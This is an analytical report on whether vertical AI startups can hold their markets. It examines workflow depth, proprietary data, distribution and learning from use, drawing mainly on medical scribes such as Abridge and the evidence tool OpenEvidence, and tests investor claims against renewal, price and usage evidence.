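# What makes vertical AI startups defensible: workflow, proprietary data, distribution and learning from use

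## What vertical AI products are and what makes a business hard to displace

A vertical AI product is an AI product built for the work of one profession or industry, such as drafting clinical notes for doctors, reviewing contracts for law firms or researching tax questions for accountants. It is usually built on a general-purpose model, which is a large AI model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini that its maker sells for all kinds of work. *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape* (Mandal and Sinha) defines a vertical application company as a business that builds user-facing software on top of an underlying model or platform.

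Medicine has two prominent kinds. An ambient scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. A medical-evidence tool answers clinical questions from medical literature and cites its sources. Both increasingly connect to the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps patients' charts, orders and bills. Six companies and products come up again and again:

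- Abridge sells an ambient scribe to hospitals, more than 300 health systems by the count of Pennic (2026), in *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*.
- OpenEvidence runs a medical-evidence tool that verified US clinicians use free of charge and that advertisers pay for.
- Epic is the largest US record vendor, that is, a company that sells EHRs. It announced its own scribe, Art, in 2025, as McGrath, in *How the AI scribe market may—or may not—shift*, reported.
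- Microsoft bought Nuance, a medical speech-recognition company, in 2022. Yang (2026), in the Chinese outlet DoNews, describes Nuance's scribe as the product Abridge set out to beat. Microsoft is also Epic's partner on Art.
- Doximity, an online network for doctors, is one of the scribe vendors that Vaid, Weldon and colleagues (2026), in *Berta*, name alongside Abridge.
- UpToDate, founded in 1992, sells clinical reference articles by named experts. Quinnipiac University's library guide calls it the market leader.

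### The four layers of a product

The model turns sound or text into new text. The ordinary software around it, which Mandal and Sinha call a harness, chooses the prompt, calls tools in the right order, keeps track of what has happened so far and catches errors. A further layer is the data the product retrieves. Retrieval means finding relevant documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model to answer from. Those documents may be public, licensed or the customer's own. Proprietary data is data that a company holds or licenses and that rivals cannot easily obtain.

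The remaining layer is the customer's own system, such as the EHR in a hospital or the document-management system in a law firm. Work starts in that system and must end there, and the AI vendor usually has no control over it.

### One visit with an ambient scribe

*Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation* (Pelletier, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio used Abridge's scribe from June 2024 to February 2025. The parent consents aloud and the child agrees. The clinician records the visit on a personal smartphone, which sends encrypted audio to cloud servers and stores nothing. A speech-recognition model transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note.

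After the visit, the clinician opens Epic and Abridge's web portal and corrects the draft in the portal, checking the transcript if something looks wrong. The clinician then moves the text into Epic with a built-in shortcut and signs it. The 84 clinicians in the analysis saved an average of 2.8 minutes of note-writing per appointment.

Dictation software is much older, but it relies on the doctor to compose the note aloud. A scribe has to produce the note from a conversation, and each stage of that process works only from the output of the stage before (Kuhn, 2026, *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*). If the software attributes a doctor's question to the patient, the note may report a symptom that the patient never mentioned. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) likewise notes that the quality of the transcript effectively determines the quality of the note.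 Omissions are hard to catch because a fluent draft doesn't show what is missing. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five products in which omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors. The clinician who signs the note is responsible for it even if they miss an error.

At Akron, the scribe produced a block of text, and a person entered it into the record. Hyperscribe, a scribe from the record vendor Canvas Medical, turns the transcript into instructions and then into commands that update the chart, with standard codes for diagnoses and drugs, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). Hyperscribe has greater workflow depth, which is the number of steps in a user's job that a product carries out inside the systems where the job is done.

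### One question to a medical-evidence tool

A dermatologist has a patient with psoriasis who also has multiple sclerosis. Two newer classes of drug, IL-17 and IL-23 inhibitors, treat psoriasis. Which is safer for this patient? Daniel Nadler, the founder of OpenEvidence, used that case in a 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, to show where older search tools struggle: the answer may sit several pages into a paper whose title is about something broader. (Sequoia is an investor in the company.)

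The doctor types the question in ordinary language, with the details of the case. *From reviews to real-time* (Gavrilova and Galli, 2026) describes how a retrieval system answers it. The operator has already cut a library of papers and guidelines into passages and converted each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes its meaning. The system converts the question into a vector too, then measures how close the question *q* is to each passage *d*, typically by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, *q·d* / (‖*q*‖‖*d*‖), which gets closer to 1 as the meanings become more similar.

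A keyword search can run in parallel so that the system doesn't miss an exact drug name. The system merges and ranks the two sets of results, then passes the top passages to a language model with instructions to answer only from those passages and to cite each one.

OpenEvidence keeps the details of its own version secret. Nadler described about half a dozen models, mostly small, that pass tasks such as retrieval and ranking to one another. In July 2026 the company added a grade for the evidence behind an answer. An A means the best study designs achievable for the question, such as randomized trials, and a D means case reports or laboratory work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The doctor gets a summary, a linked list of references and a box for follow-up questions.

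OpenEvidence's references seem to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that the tool returned for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not address the harder question of whether the cited papers support the answers.

OpenEvidence's answers can also change when a question is repeated. In *OpenEvidence*, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) describe requesting an in-depth report on cervical screening twice, a month apart. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23. UpToDate, which costs $579 a year, has an article on the subject that has 74 references and lists its authors.

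### Why rented models raise the question

A competent software team can now build an AI scribe mostly from other companies' models. Included Health, a telehealth company, built its own with OpenAI's Whisper for the transcript and GPT-4o for the note. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (Morse, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 540 of the company's clinicians have tried it. Singapore General Hospital also built a scribe on GPT-4o, and it supports five languages, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*.

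The public health system of Alberta, Canada, has gone furthest in building its own scribe. Over eight months, 198 emergency physicians used it for 22,148 sessions. Vaid and colleagues put the operating cost below $30 per physician per month, compared with $99 to $600 for commercial scribes. This comparison makes the in-house tool look somewhat cheaper than it is, because it sets only servers, model usage and storage against a vendor's full price and leaves out the work Alberta's staff did to build and maintain the software. Physicians also had to copy and paste each note into the EHR. Still, a customer that can build a passable substitute is in a strong position to negotiate when its vendor's contract comes up for renewal.

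Mandal and Sinha see the same thing in law, where they judge that GPT, Claude and Gemini are often interchangeable as the models behind the leading products. Model makers can also sell their own products to a profession. Anthropic released Claude for Legal in May 2026 with connections to more than 20 outside platforms, including Harvey, a legal AI startup it now competes with.

In health care, a model maker can evidently be a startup's partner in one market and a threat in another. In January, Axios (2026) observed that Anthropic and OpenAI had yet to build products for the specialty areas where OpenEvidence and Doximity work, and that startups were turning to specialty data as a barrier. By September, Anthropic and OpenEvidence were partners in a project to bring OpenEvidence's tool to physicians in Africa and Asia (Landi, 2026).

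Some vertical companies build their own models rather than only renting them. In September 2026 OpenEvidence released three models for clinicians. It also announced another, Darwin, which answered every question correctly on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, according to Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Abridge is developing custom models with the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to Pennic (2026), in *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*. How much a custom model protects a company depends on how much worse a rented model would do the same job. An exam score can't establish that difference, because doctors use these products for clinical work.

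### What a defensible business looks like from outside

A business is defensible if it keeps customers and profit after capable rivals enter the market. Investors call the cause a "moat", but they use the word loosely. The effect is easier to measure by checking whether customers still renew once a rival has arrived, what price they pay, and what margin the vendor keeps.

Any one of these figures can mislead on its own. Suppose a scribe company charges $250 per doctor per month and spends $50 of that on running the service. A good rival then launches at $100, and the company matches that price. Its renewal rate is 100%, but its monthly margin per doctor has fallen from $200 to $50.

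Long contracts can also delay a new competitor's effect on customer retention. After Epic announced Art, Tom Kelly, the chief executive of the scribe company Heidi Health, told McGrath to expect some lower prices at renewal. Kelly also thought hospitals might find it quite easy to drop a scribe whose main selling point was its integration with Epic. But Ambience Healthcare, another scribe company, had signed a five-year agreement with the Cleveland Clinic in February 2025, so whether the clinic renews in 2030 will be better evidence of Epic's effect than whether it is still a customer in 2028.

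Valuations can't replace such figures because they reflect what investors expect. Fast growth shows that people want a product, but not whether they would be just as happy with a rival's. OpenEvidence reached a valuation of $12 billion in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Healthcare AI startup OpenEvidence raises $250M at $12B valuation*, 2026). Its users paid nothing and its revenue came from advertisements, so for a company like this, the renewals to watch are those of its advertisers.

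### Three barriers

A company may hold its market because rivals cannot get an input it uses. Nadler said in 2025 that, to the best of his knowledge, OpenEvidence was the only AI company that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had allowed to train on its articles. While that lasts, a rival cannot get the same material through engineering skill alone.

In other cases rivals have the inputs but still cannot copy the product, perhaps because it took years of awkward integration work or depends on corrections from users they do not have.

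A business can also be hard to displace because customers won't switch to a rival whose product is just as good. A switching cost is the money, time and risk involved in moving to a rival. At Akron, adopting a scribe required a business associate agreement (the contract that US privacy law requires before a vendor handles patient data), a cybersecurity review and an hour of training for each clinician. Changing vendors would probably require most of that again.

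These barriers fail for different reasons. A publisher can sign a second licensee. Well-funded rivals can catch up on engineering, and Mandal and Sinha expect them to match the integrations that legal AI companies have built. A security review that slows down a startup may be no obstacle to Epic, which already holds the patient data.

### The four-part argument and its rivals

The case for vertical AI companies combines workflow depth, retrieval from proprietary data, distribution and learning from use. Distribution is how a product reaches users and buyers. Learning from use means improving a product through its users' questions, corrections and choices. Insight Partners, a venture investor, singles out workflow depth and proprietary data as areas where such companies can build real moats. It has a financial interest in the question because it led an $80 million investment in Jump, an AI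 note-taker for financial advisers.

The four elements are supposed to feed one another. In Nadler's account, OpenEvidence gave its app away, senior editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* became heavy users, and they then approached the company about including their content, which improved the product. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company began offering hospitals free integration with their EHRs in December 2026, so a company that started with distribution is now adding workflow depth. Abridge started on the workflow side, with notes, and has added an assistant that draws on the patient's chart to support clinical decisions. Each may become the capable rival that tests how hard the other is to displace.

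Three groups doubt that the combination is what makes a business hard to displace. The first thinks distribution matters most and the other advantages follow from it. (Mandal and Sinha hold nearly the opposite view, that distribution can only reinforce a product with strengths of its own.) The second expects general-purpose models to improve until specialised software adds too little to be worth paying for. The third expects the record vendors to win because they own the system where the note is stored. Epic's scribe had already reached inpatient nurses at a Florida hospital by July 2026, as Pennic (2026) reported in *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic’s Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing*.

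## The case for workflow depth and built-in expertise

A hospital can buy a decent transcript, draft note or literature search from any of several companies. People who think vertical AI companies are defensible mostly accept this, but argue that a rival may be able to copy any one part of a product and still struggle to copy the whole.

Workflow depth can protect a startup because a rival has to match every step. Suppose a product carries out six steps of a job, and a well-funded rival has a 90% chance of matching each one to a customer's satisfaction within a year. If those chances are independent, the rival has about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of matching all six. At 80% per step, the chance is 26%. This calculation overstates the protection because the real chances are surely not independent. A team that builds one integration well will probably build the next one well too.

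A startup could also be harder to displace if a later step in the work needs material that only an earlier step collects, because a rival then can't enter in the middle. And each customer has its own systems and rules, so a rival has to redo part of the job at every hospital or firm it wins.

Mandal and Sinha make the fullest version of this argument in a white paper published in June 2026 by CodeX, a legal-technology centre at Stanford. They expect better models to erode the value of any single workflow or tool, but not the value of a combination of them. They sort the parts into five levels, and Sinha (2026) explains in *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Companies* that competitors can replicate the weaker levels more easily.

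### Five levels, from procedures to judgement

To build workflows into a product, a vendor writes down how one customer handles a task and turns that into instructions for a model. A general-purpose model won't learn these procedures on its own because they are specific to one company. Mandal and Sinha still rank workflows and the user interface lowest, because a competitor willing to spend the money can write the same instructions.

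Their example is Decagon, which sells AI customer-service agents, and its client Chime, a US banking app. Decagon encoded Chime's procedures for replacing a lost card, tracking a direct deposit and managing text-message subscriptions. A competitor, Sierra, works in much the same way, and buyers run trials to compare vendors.

The most impressive figures here are reported by the companies themselves. In *Chime scales member support with AI-powered automation*, Decagon reports that its agents resolve about 70% of Chime's chats and calls and handle more than a million calls a month. It also reports that Chime cut support costs by 60% and doubled satisfaction scores, citing Chime's 2025 IPO filing for both figures. But Decagon adds that Chime uses a range of technology partners, so Decagon's share of the saving is unclear. Chime (2025) told investors that its voicebot had more than doubled satisfaction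 compared with its old voice system. The old system is a weak baseline, and Sierra might have achieved a similar improvement.

Mandal and Sinha rate the second level, specialised tools and integrations, as a medium barrier. Older business systems hold much of the data an agent needs, but they predate agents, and sellers of general-purpose tools tend to avoid the tedious work of connecting to them. The legal AI companies Harvey and Legora have done that work for law firms' document systems, but the barrier is only medium because the work is engineering.

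Compliance comes third. Mandal and Sinha count only the work beyond the minimum that every vendor must meet to sell at all, since the minimum can't separate one vendor from another. This extra work matters most where breaking a rule brings criminal liability or a ruinous fine. It matters less where the rules are only advisory, or where the fine is small enough that a business may treat it as a cost. Under strict rules, customers will pay for predictable output that an auditor can trace, which a language model doesn't supply by itself. A firm that has built a tool into its supervision and record-keeping would also have to validate any replacement from scratch.

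For example, Jump, the note-taker for financial advisers, records client meetings and turns them into notes, tasks, emails and records that a compliance department can inspect. US advisers answer to overlapping rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, from FINRA (the body that oversees brokers) and from the states. Each advisory firm sets Jump's retention periods, access rights and audit trails to suit its own policies. Mandal and Sinha think that makers of general note-taking software won't take on this work, and that Jump can charge more as a result, though they give no prices.

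Jump's reach is also self-reported. According to FinTech Global's *Jump secures $80m Series B to scale AI for advisors* (2026), Jump says it reached 27,000 advisers less than two years after launch, which Mandal and Sinha equate to about one in ten US advisers. They list the insurer Allianz Life as a customer, but its venture arm joined Jump's $80 million funding round (Jump, 2026), so Allianz Life is not a wholly independent source.

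Jump's fast growth slightly weakens the argument. If one startup could pass compliance review at so many firms in under two years, a second might do the same. The second would face a harder sale, because firms that had already approved Jump would need a reason to review another vendor. Compliance is therefore more a switching cost than a barrier to entry, and it protects whichever vendor a firm approved first.

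Mandal and Sinha call the fourth level "the Brain". It combines the customer's own history with data that is hard to obtain or curate, and suggests better ways to operate. They rate it high because the history accumulates, making it harder to leave with each year of use.

Accordance, a startup that David Yue and Finsam Samson founded in 2024, does this for tax accountants. It combines a library of statutes, accounting standards, court decisions and treaties with each firm's past conclusions and client facts. Anyone careful enough could assemble the same library. A firm would hate to lose its past conclusions and client facts, but it owns that information, and a rival could presumably import some of it. Accordance had raised $13 million and had, by its own count, a little over 50 accounting teams as customers. Few of them can have built up enough history in the product to show whether that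 history keeps them from leaving.

The highest level is embedded judgement, meaning software that encodes an expert practitioner's sense of what to do at the difficult points of a long task and improves as it observes more decisions. Mandal and Sinha give no example of a company that has reached this level, and they call such judgement very hard to codify today. In the summary, Sinha describes it as the level "most exposed to model progress". The ranking measures how hard a barrier would be for a competitor to copy, so even the strongest barrier can become unnecessary when a better general-purpose model arrives.

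### What investors mean by workflow

Investors tend to put workflow at or near the top of the list. Gatto and Sheff (2025), in *Building a moat in the age of AI*, explain why Insight Partners does. By "workflow" they mean software in which people create, share and store their work all day. Mandal and Sinha put workflow at their bottom level, but they use the word for a set of written procedures, so the two views conflict less than they appear to.

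Their example is Filevine, which spent a decade building case management, time tracking and billing for law firms before it added AI. A lawyer can now draft a demand letter in the software that holds the case file. For newer companies, they recommend sending engineers to sit with the customer, map its processes and automate them one by one, as the accounting startup Basis does. The vendor is supposed to learn something from each installation that speeds up the next. They think a well-tuned chat window can win early users without making a company defensible.

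By this standard, Abridge has only part of what an investor should want, because doctors create the note with Abridge but store it in Epic.

Christine Kim made a similar case earlier in *Vertical AI*, a 2024 essay for Greylock, another venture firm. Kim ranked data above models and told founders to build deep workflows around that data. Kim expected startups to rely first on access to data for protection, and later on the data customers create by using the product. The essay has held up well on medicine. Kim already described AI scribes as an increasingly saturated market and predicted that a scribe company would have to become a platform to dominate the category. Kim named prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves treatment in advance, as the next opportunity.

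Both firms have money at stake. Insight owns shares in Filevine and in nearly every other company that Gatto and Sheff present as a model, as well as in Jump. Greylock's essay recommends Responsiv and Notable Health, two of the firm's own investments. But Insight has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would also gain if they took over some of these markets.

### One patient through Abridge's product

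Abridge is a better test of the assembled-product argument than Decagon, Jump or Accordance because it has added so many steps to the one it started with. In Fierce Healthcare's *Abridge launches gen AI tool for inpatient clinicians, adds outpatient orders feature*, its chief executive, Shiv Rao, described clinical notes as a "wedge".

Before the doctor enters the room, Abridge summarizes the patient's history and what has changed since the last visit, with links to the chart. A rival would need permission to read the chart, which means a security review and a privacy contract with each hospital.

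#### The note

The University of Oklahoma's *Abridge Ambient AI*, a guide for its clinicians, describes a smoother process than the one Akron Children's Hospital used in 2024. The doctor starts recording the visit in Haiku, Epic's phone app, and the finished note arrives in Epic's main program for the doctor to review and sign, so nobody has to copy text from a separate portal.

To match this, a rival needs Epic's cooperation as well as the hospital's. The draft also has to fit the way the hospital's clinicians write notes. For patients on the wards, Abridge lets the clinician choose an admission, progress or consultation note, and Epic files the draft under the right type. Clinicians can apply their own templates and stored phrases to the draft.

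#### Orders

Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "I'm going to raise your water pill, and I'd like an ultrasound of your heart." Abridge drafts both orders for the doctor to approve. Abridge's *Product Pulse* describes how the software must match each request to an item in that hospital's order catalogue and in its preference lists, which are the hospital's usual choices of drug, dose and test. This matching is harder than recognising the request.

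Abridge began with a pilot of medication orders in Epic's Workshop, a programme in which Epic develops features with outside companies (Abridge, 2025). It later added laboratory tests, imaging, referrals, immunisations and other orders. A rival would need similar access from Epic and would then have to match orders to each hospital's list, since a list that works in one hospital may be wrong in another.

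#### Coding

For billing, Abridge suggests the visit's diagnosis codes and calculates the level of service, which sets the doctor's fee. It sends the diagnoses to the patient's record before the doctor signs the note. Since August 2026, clinicians have also been able to see the evidence for the level of service and recalculate it by time spent or by the complexity of the decisions. One reason for this, according to Abridge's *Now in Practice* (2026), is that a code nobody examined at the time can cause trouble in an audit months later.

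Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* warns that AI scribes produce more detailed notes, which coding software can then search for extra or more severe diagnoses to bill. The association represents the insurers that pay these bills, but the incentive it describes is real. Abridge has arranged for AHIMA, the professional association for medical coders, to support the quality and auditability of its codes.

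Medical billing codes are national, so every vendor can learn them. But a newcomer has not yet earned the trust of a hospital's coding department or built a record of passing audits, and doing both takes several billing cycles.

#### Prior authorisation

Say the doctor also wants a heart MRI, and the patient's insurer requires approval first. Abridge's tool compares the conversation with the rules of that patient's health plan and, before the visit ends, prompts the doctor to supply whatever is missing, according to *Prior auth plot twist* in Becker's Hospital Review. The doctor reviews the request before it goes to the insurer.

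The rules differ from plan to plan and change. Abridge is designing the tool with Highmark Health, which owns both an insurer and a 14-hospital network, so one partner can speak for both sides of the dispute. For other insurers, Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* reported, Abridge turned to Availity, a data network connected to more than 95% of US payers. Availity deals with over 2,000 trading partners, so a rival could probably seek a connection too, but joint design with an insurer would take longer to reproduce.

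This step is also among the least finished. In January 2026 Abridge (2026) described the product with Availity as still in development.

#### Decision support

When a doctor asks whether a heart-failure drug is safe for a patient with weak kidneys, Abridge answers from medical literature and the patient's test results. To do the same, a rival would need licences for the literature, access to the patient's chart and the hospital's approval to combine them.

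The assembled product helps Abridge most with getting hospital approval. In August 2026 the company offered this assistant to every clinician at its partner hospitals, including those who don't use its scribe. The assistant relies on the security review, data rules and EHR connection that the hospital has already approved, so Abridge (2026) could present it as a change to an existing deployment, while a newcomer would have to ask for a full evaluation. Matt Kull, the chief information officer of Inova Health, said that in choosing Abridge "we made a platform decision, not a documentation purchase".

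Clinicians seem to use the assistant. In Abridge's announcement, Robert Bart of the hospital group UPMC said that more than 60% of its Abridge users had taken it up, mostly after discovering it themselves, with no additional training or campaign. Abridge says more than half of eligible clinicians across its customers use it each month. These are the company's figures and the views of satisfied customers. They measure use of a tool that is one click away, so they can't be used to predict how many clinicians would keep using it if an equally convenient one were available.

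Many hospitals have their own treatment protocols, and in June Abridge (2026) said it would add them to the assistant "in the near term". These protocols may be the hardest part to copy. A rival can license the same journals, but it would have to collect each hospital's protocols separately and keep them up to date.

#### Review before billing

The patient gets worse and spends a week in hospital. After discharge, coders assign the stay to a diagnosis-related group, a category that largely determines how much the hospital is paid. In September 2026 Abridge launched software that checks this coding. Pennic (2026) reports in *Abridge Enters the Mid-Revenue Cycle with Pre-Bill AI* that the software compares the codes with the evidence from the stay and flags conflicts before the claim goes out. It might flag a conflict over whether a kidney injury was present on arrival, which matters because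 hospitals can lose money and reputation over conditions that patients acquire on the ward. Hospital staff decide whether to hold, adjust or release the claim.

Older billing review tools read only the signed discharge summary. Abridge can also use the bedside conversations it recorded, which a company that sells only billing review doesn't have. Its billing review therefore depends on the earlier step of recording. The advantage depends on how often a recording settles something that the signed notes leave open. If that is rare, the older tools remain good enough.

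### How much rivals have already matched

Abridge may be expanding from a strong position to build a stronger one, or it may be moving away from a product that no longer protects it. Healthcare Innovation's *Abridge Seeks to Connect Care Delivery, Payment, Research* favours the second explanation, describing AI note-taking in June 2026 as "more of a commodity" that drives vendors to add steps before and after the visit. Sarah Rush of Akron Children's Hospital, an Abridge customer, made a similar point, saying that clinicians now simply expect the scribe to work well and that the newer tools make the difference.

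The two explanations are compatible. But if the note has become a commodity, everything depends on the added steps, and Abridge's rivals are adding them too:

- Suki, another scribe company, also turns spoken prescriptions into draft orders, complete with quantity and refills.
- Ambience was already selling notes, coding and documentation checks when it raised $243 million in July 2025, as HIT Consultant reported. It launched tools for hospital nurses on 23 June 2026, according to Pennic (2026), in *Ambience Healthcare Unveils AI-Native Inpatient Nursing Suite to Reduce Cognitive Burden*. Abridge had promoted its own nursing product twelve days earlier.
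- Heidi moved from writing notes to agents that carry out clinical tasks in October 2026, according to Pennic (2026), in *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*.

This list shows that several companies can build the individual steps, as Mandal and Sinha concede for both workflows and integrations. It doesn't prove that the products are equal, because a feature with the same name may work much worse. Gatto and Sheff point out that AI coding tools have shortened the path from idea to product, which should make workflows and integrations cheaper to copy.

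Abridge has shown that a capable company can redo its integrations. In September 2026 it won a place on a $775.7 million contract with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*). The work covers both the department's older record system and the newer federal one. If Abridge can connect to those, a rival of similar skill can presumably build the same integrations for Epic's customers that Abridge has.

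The remaining advantages (approvals, local settings and the links between steps) look stronger, but they favour any company whose product the hospital already uses. Ambience has the same advantage at the Cleveland Clinic that Abridge has at UPMC, and Epic has it at every hospital that uses its records software.

A rival also doesn't have to copy steps that a customer never uses. Alberta's emergency physicians got by with a home-made scribe that required them to paste each note into the record. A hospital that wants only notes can compare vendors on notes alone, and Abridge's work on insurance claims will matter little. In June 2026 Rao told MedCity News (2026) that more than 300 health systems would go live with the new platform within 12 months. Some customers therefore don't have the full product yet, so its ability to retain them is untested.

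### What renewals would show

Mandal and Sinha base their ranking on examples they chose, all of them companies that have raised money and won customers. They include no company that failed despite deep integrations or careful compliance, and most of their examples are young. The ranking is mostly sensible, but it doesn't show how much longer a company at level three lasts than one at level one.

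In *What If There Is No Moat*, the investor Tunguz argues that application companies build their protection, such as embedded workflows, through years of execution, while early technical advantages disappear within a year. This may well be right, but the claim is hard to check early on, because a company that is slowly building a barrier can look identical in its second year to a company that will never have one.

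Growth inside existing customers is the closest thing to evidence so far. Abridge (2026) announced that BJC Health and WashU Medicine in St. Louis started 450 clinicians on Abridge in 2025, evaluated the results and had extended access to about 4,000 by September 2026. An organisation that measures a product and then buys much more of it probably finds it useful. But it hasn't yet faced the decision that matters for defensibility, which is whether to renew when a good rival offers a lower price.

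Suppose 100 hospitals come up for renewal after a strong competitor has entered. Sixty use only the notes, and 42 of those renew at an average discount of 30%. The other 40 use four or more steps, and 36 of those renew at a 5% discount. If hospitals within each group had been paying equal amounts, the vendor keeps 49% of its old revenue from the first group (0.7 × 0.7) and about 86% from the second (0.9 × 0.95). A gap that large would be the best evidence so far for the assembled-product argument.

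Even then, the extra steps might not be the cause, because hospitals that like a vendor tend to adopt more of its products and would renew more often regardless. It would help to compare hospitals that received the extra steps early with hospitals that received them late for reasons unrelated to how much they liked the vendor, such as the order in which it could connect their record systems. The count should also exclude new users at existing customers, as at BJC, since that growth can hide the loss of other customers. And it should separate hospitals that invited competing bids from those that let the contract roll over, because a renewal without competing bids is little evidence of how the vendor would fare against a rival.

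The same method could test the five levels. If Mandal and Sinha's ranking is right, customers of a company like Accordance should be harder to lure away than customers of a company like Decagon after both have faced a capable competitor for a few years. An unbiased sample would have to include the companies that closed.

Prices may be more informative than renewals. If hospitals that use six of Abridge's steps win the same discounts as hospitals that use one, then Abridge must supply the added steps to stay in the market, and the hospitals get most of the benefit.

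## The case for reaching users first

Abridge had to persuade a hospital before that hospital's doctors could use its scribe. OpenEvidence went to the doctors first, and people who think distribution matters most prefer that order. They argue that once a profession uses a product habitually, the company that owns it can gain the other advantages easily, because publishers, hospitals and advertisers want to reach the product's users.

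Doctors form this habit because they have little time. A doctor with a question between patients will probably open the tool that worked last time rather than compare several, and so may never try a rival that is only as good. A doctor who has checked an app's references many times and found them sound also comes to trust it, and has less reason to look elsewhere.

A large user base then gives the company bargaining power with publishers and hospitals. By the time of Nadler's 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, OpenEvidence had sent physicians to medical journals' pages millions of times, which gave publishers a reason to license their articles to it. A hospital can easily turn down an unknown tool, but if half its doctors already have it on their phones, they will either fight a refusal or keep using the tool without the hospital's knowledge.

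### How OpenEvidence spread

Nadler and Zachary Ziegler founded OpenEvidence in 2021, according to Contrary Research's profile *OpenEvidence* (Shen, 2025), or in 2022, according to Fierce Healthcare. Nadler had already sold Kensho, an AI company for financial data, to S&P Global. Ziegler came from a doctoral programme in machine learning at Harvard. The company launched out of a Mayo Clinic startup programme in 2023.

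Nadler knew from Kensho how slowly large organisations buy software. In the Sequoia interview he described a startup's first year of selling to hospitals. Even a well-connected founder waits three or four months for a first meeting. It goes well, but the next one, with a responsible-AI committee, is three months later, and the committee's strategy changes in the meantime. After a year, the startup is on its third or fourth meeting and no doctor has used the product.

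OpenEvidence put a free app in the app store. US clinicians register with their National Provider Identifier, a number that identifies each health professional, and can start asking questions. Because the app is free, no hospital has to approve a purchase.

OpenEvidence's original search product also needed nothing from a patient's record. Abridge needed the privacy contract and security review that slowed its arrival at Akron because its scribe handles patient data. A dermatologist can ask OpenEvidence which psoriasis drug is safer in multiple sclerosis without identifying anyone, as when searching PubMed, the public index of medical papers. OpenEvidence announced compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, only in April 2025, so much of its early growth happened outside the hospitals' approval process.

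That arrangement depended on doctors leaving out identifying details, and a hospital can't easily check whether they do. Some hospitals remained wary even after April 2025. MaineHealth tells its doctors not to enter protected health information, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026).

Nadler attributes all of the early growth to doctors telling other doctors. The way doctors use the product makes this believable, even though founders often make such claims to investors. Nadler's explanation is that most questions concern cases a doctor might see once or twice in a career. This fits a study published in JAMA in October 2026, which found that 35% to 88% of doctors' questions fell outside their own field, depending on the specialty, according to the French-language site Iamedicale (2026). Doctors might otherwise take those questions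 to a colleague, who is also the person most likely to recommend an app.

From December 2024 the company added reasons to keep the app open during a working day:

- OpenEvidence 2.0, in December 2024, brought more than 50 clinical calculators, patient handouts and draft letters to insurers.
- In April 2025 doctors could start earning free continuing-education credits by reviewing their past questions and taking short tests.
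- Visits, in August 2025, transcribed appointments and drafted notes. Doctors could also upload patient documents and search them.
- A privacy-compliant phone dialer followed in December 2025, according to Asplund, in *OpenEvidence vs Doximity*.

OpenEvidence reached hospitals last. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) put it inside its EHR in March 2026. Clinicians there sign in with their usual hospital credentials, and UTMB (2026) reports strong growth since then in the number of users and questions. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because use was rising quickly across the country.

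In December 2026, OpenEvidence began offering every US health system and practice a free integration that works with any EHR and includes support for the hospital's privacy contract, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026). So the company is now taking its product through the approval process it originally avoided, but with users at the hospitals who already want it. Hughes suggests that the free offer could set OpenEvidence apart in a crowded market.

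The method hasn't worked everywhere. OpenEvidence has withdrawn from the EU and the UK, according to *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article that draws on the Financial Times.

### How many doctors use it

In the Sequoia interview alone, Nadler gave several figures for OpenEvidence's use. He said that over 100,000 US physicians were using it that day, then that perhaps 100,000 used it each month. He then said that more than 200,000 people logged in and asked questions, out of 300,000 to 400,000 monthly users. He put the share of US doctors using it at somewhere between 10% and 25%.

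Later figures also vary because people count different things. The most careful ones come from the JAMA study, which Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes. It covered 270 million questions from 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. The study wasn't entirely independent, because three of its authors work for OpenEvidence and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company.

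Most of the other figures come from the company, sometimes through a newspaper. Currier (2026), for example, quotes a New York Times article from June.

| When | Figure | Origin | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 355 clinicians active in the month | JAMA study | Harvard Medical School |
| Mid-2025 | 40% of US physicians use it | Company | Shen |
| December 2025 | 18 million consultations in the month | Company | Fierce Healthcare |
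| January 2026 | More than 40% of US physicians use it daily, on average | Company | Fierce Healthcare |
| May 2026 | 30 million questions and consultations in the month | Company | Currier |
| June 2026 | 703,265 clinicians active in the month | JAMA study | Harvard Medical School |
| July 2026 | A majority of US physicians use it daily, on average | Company | OpenEvidence press release |
| October 2026 | More than 42 million questions in one month | Company | Stenlund |

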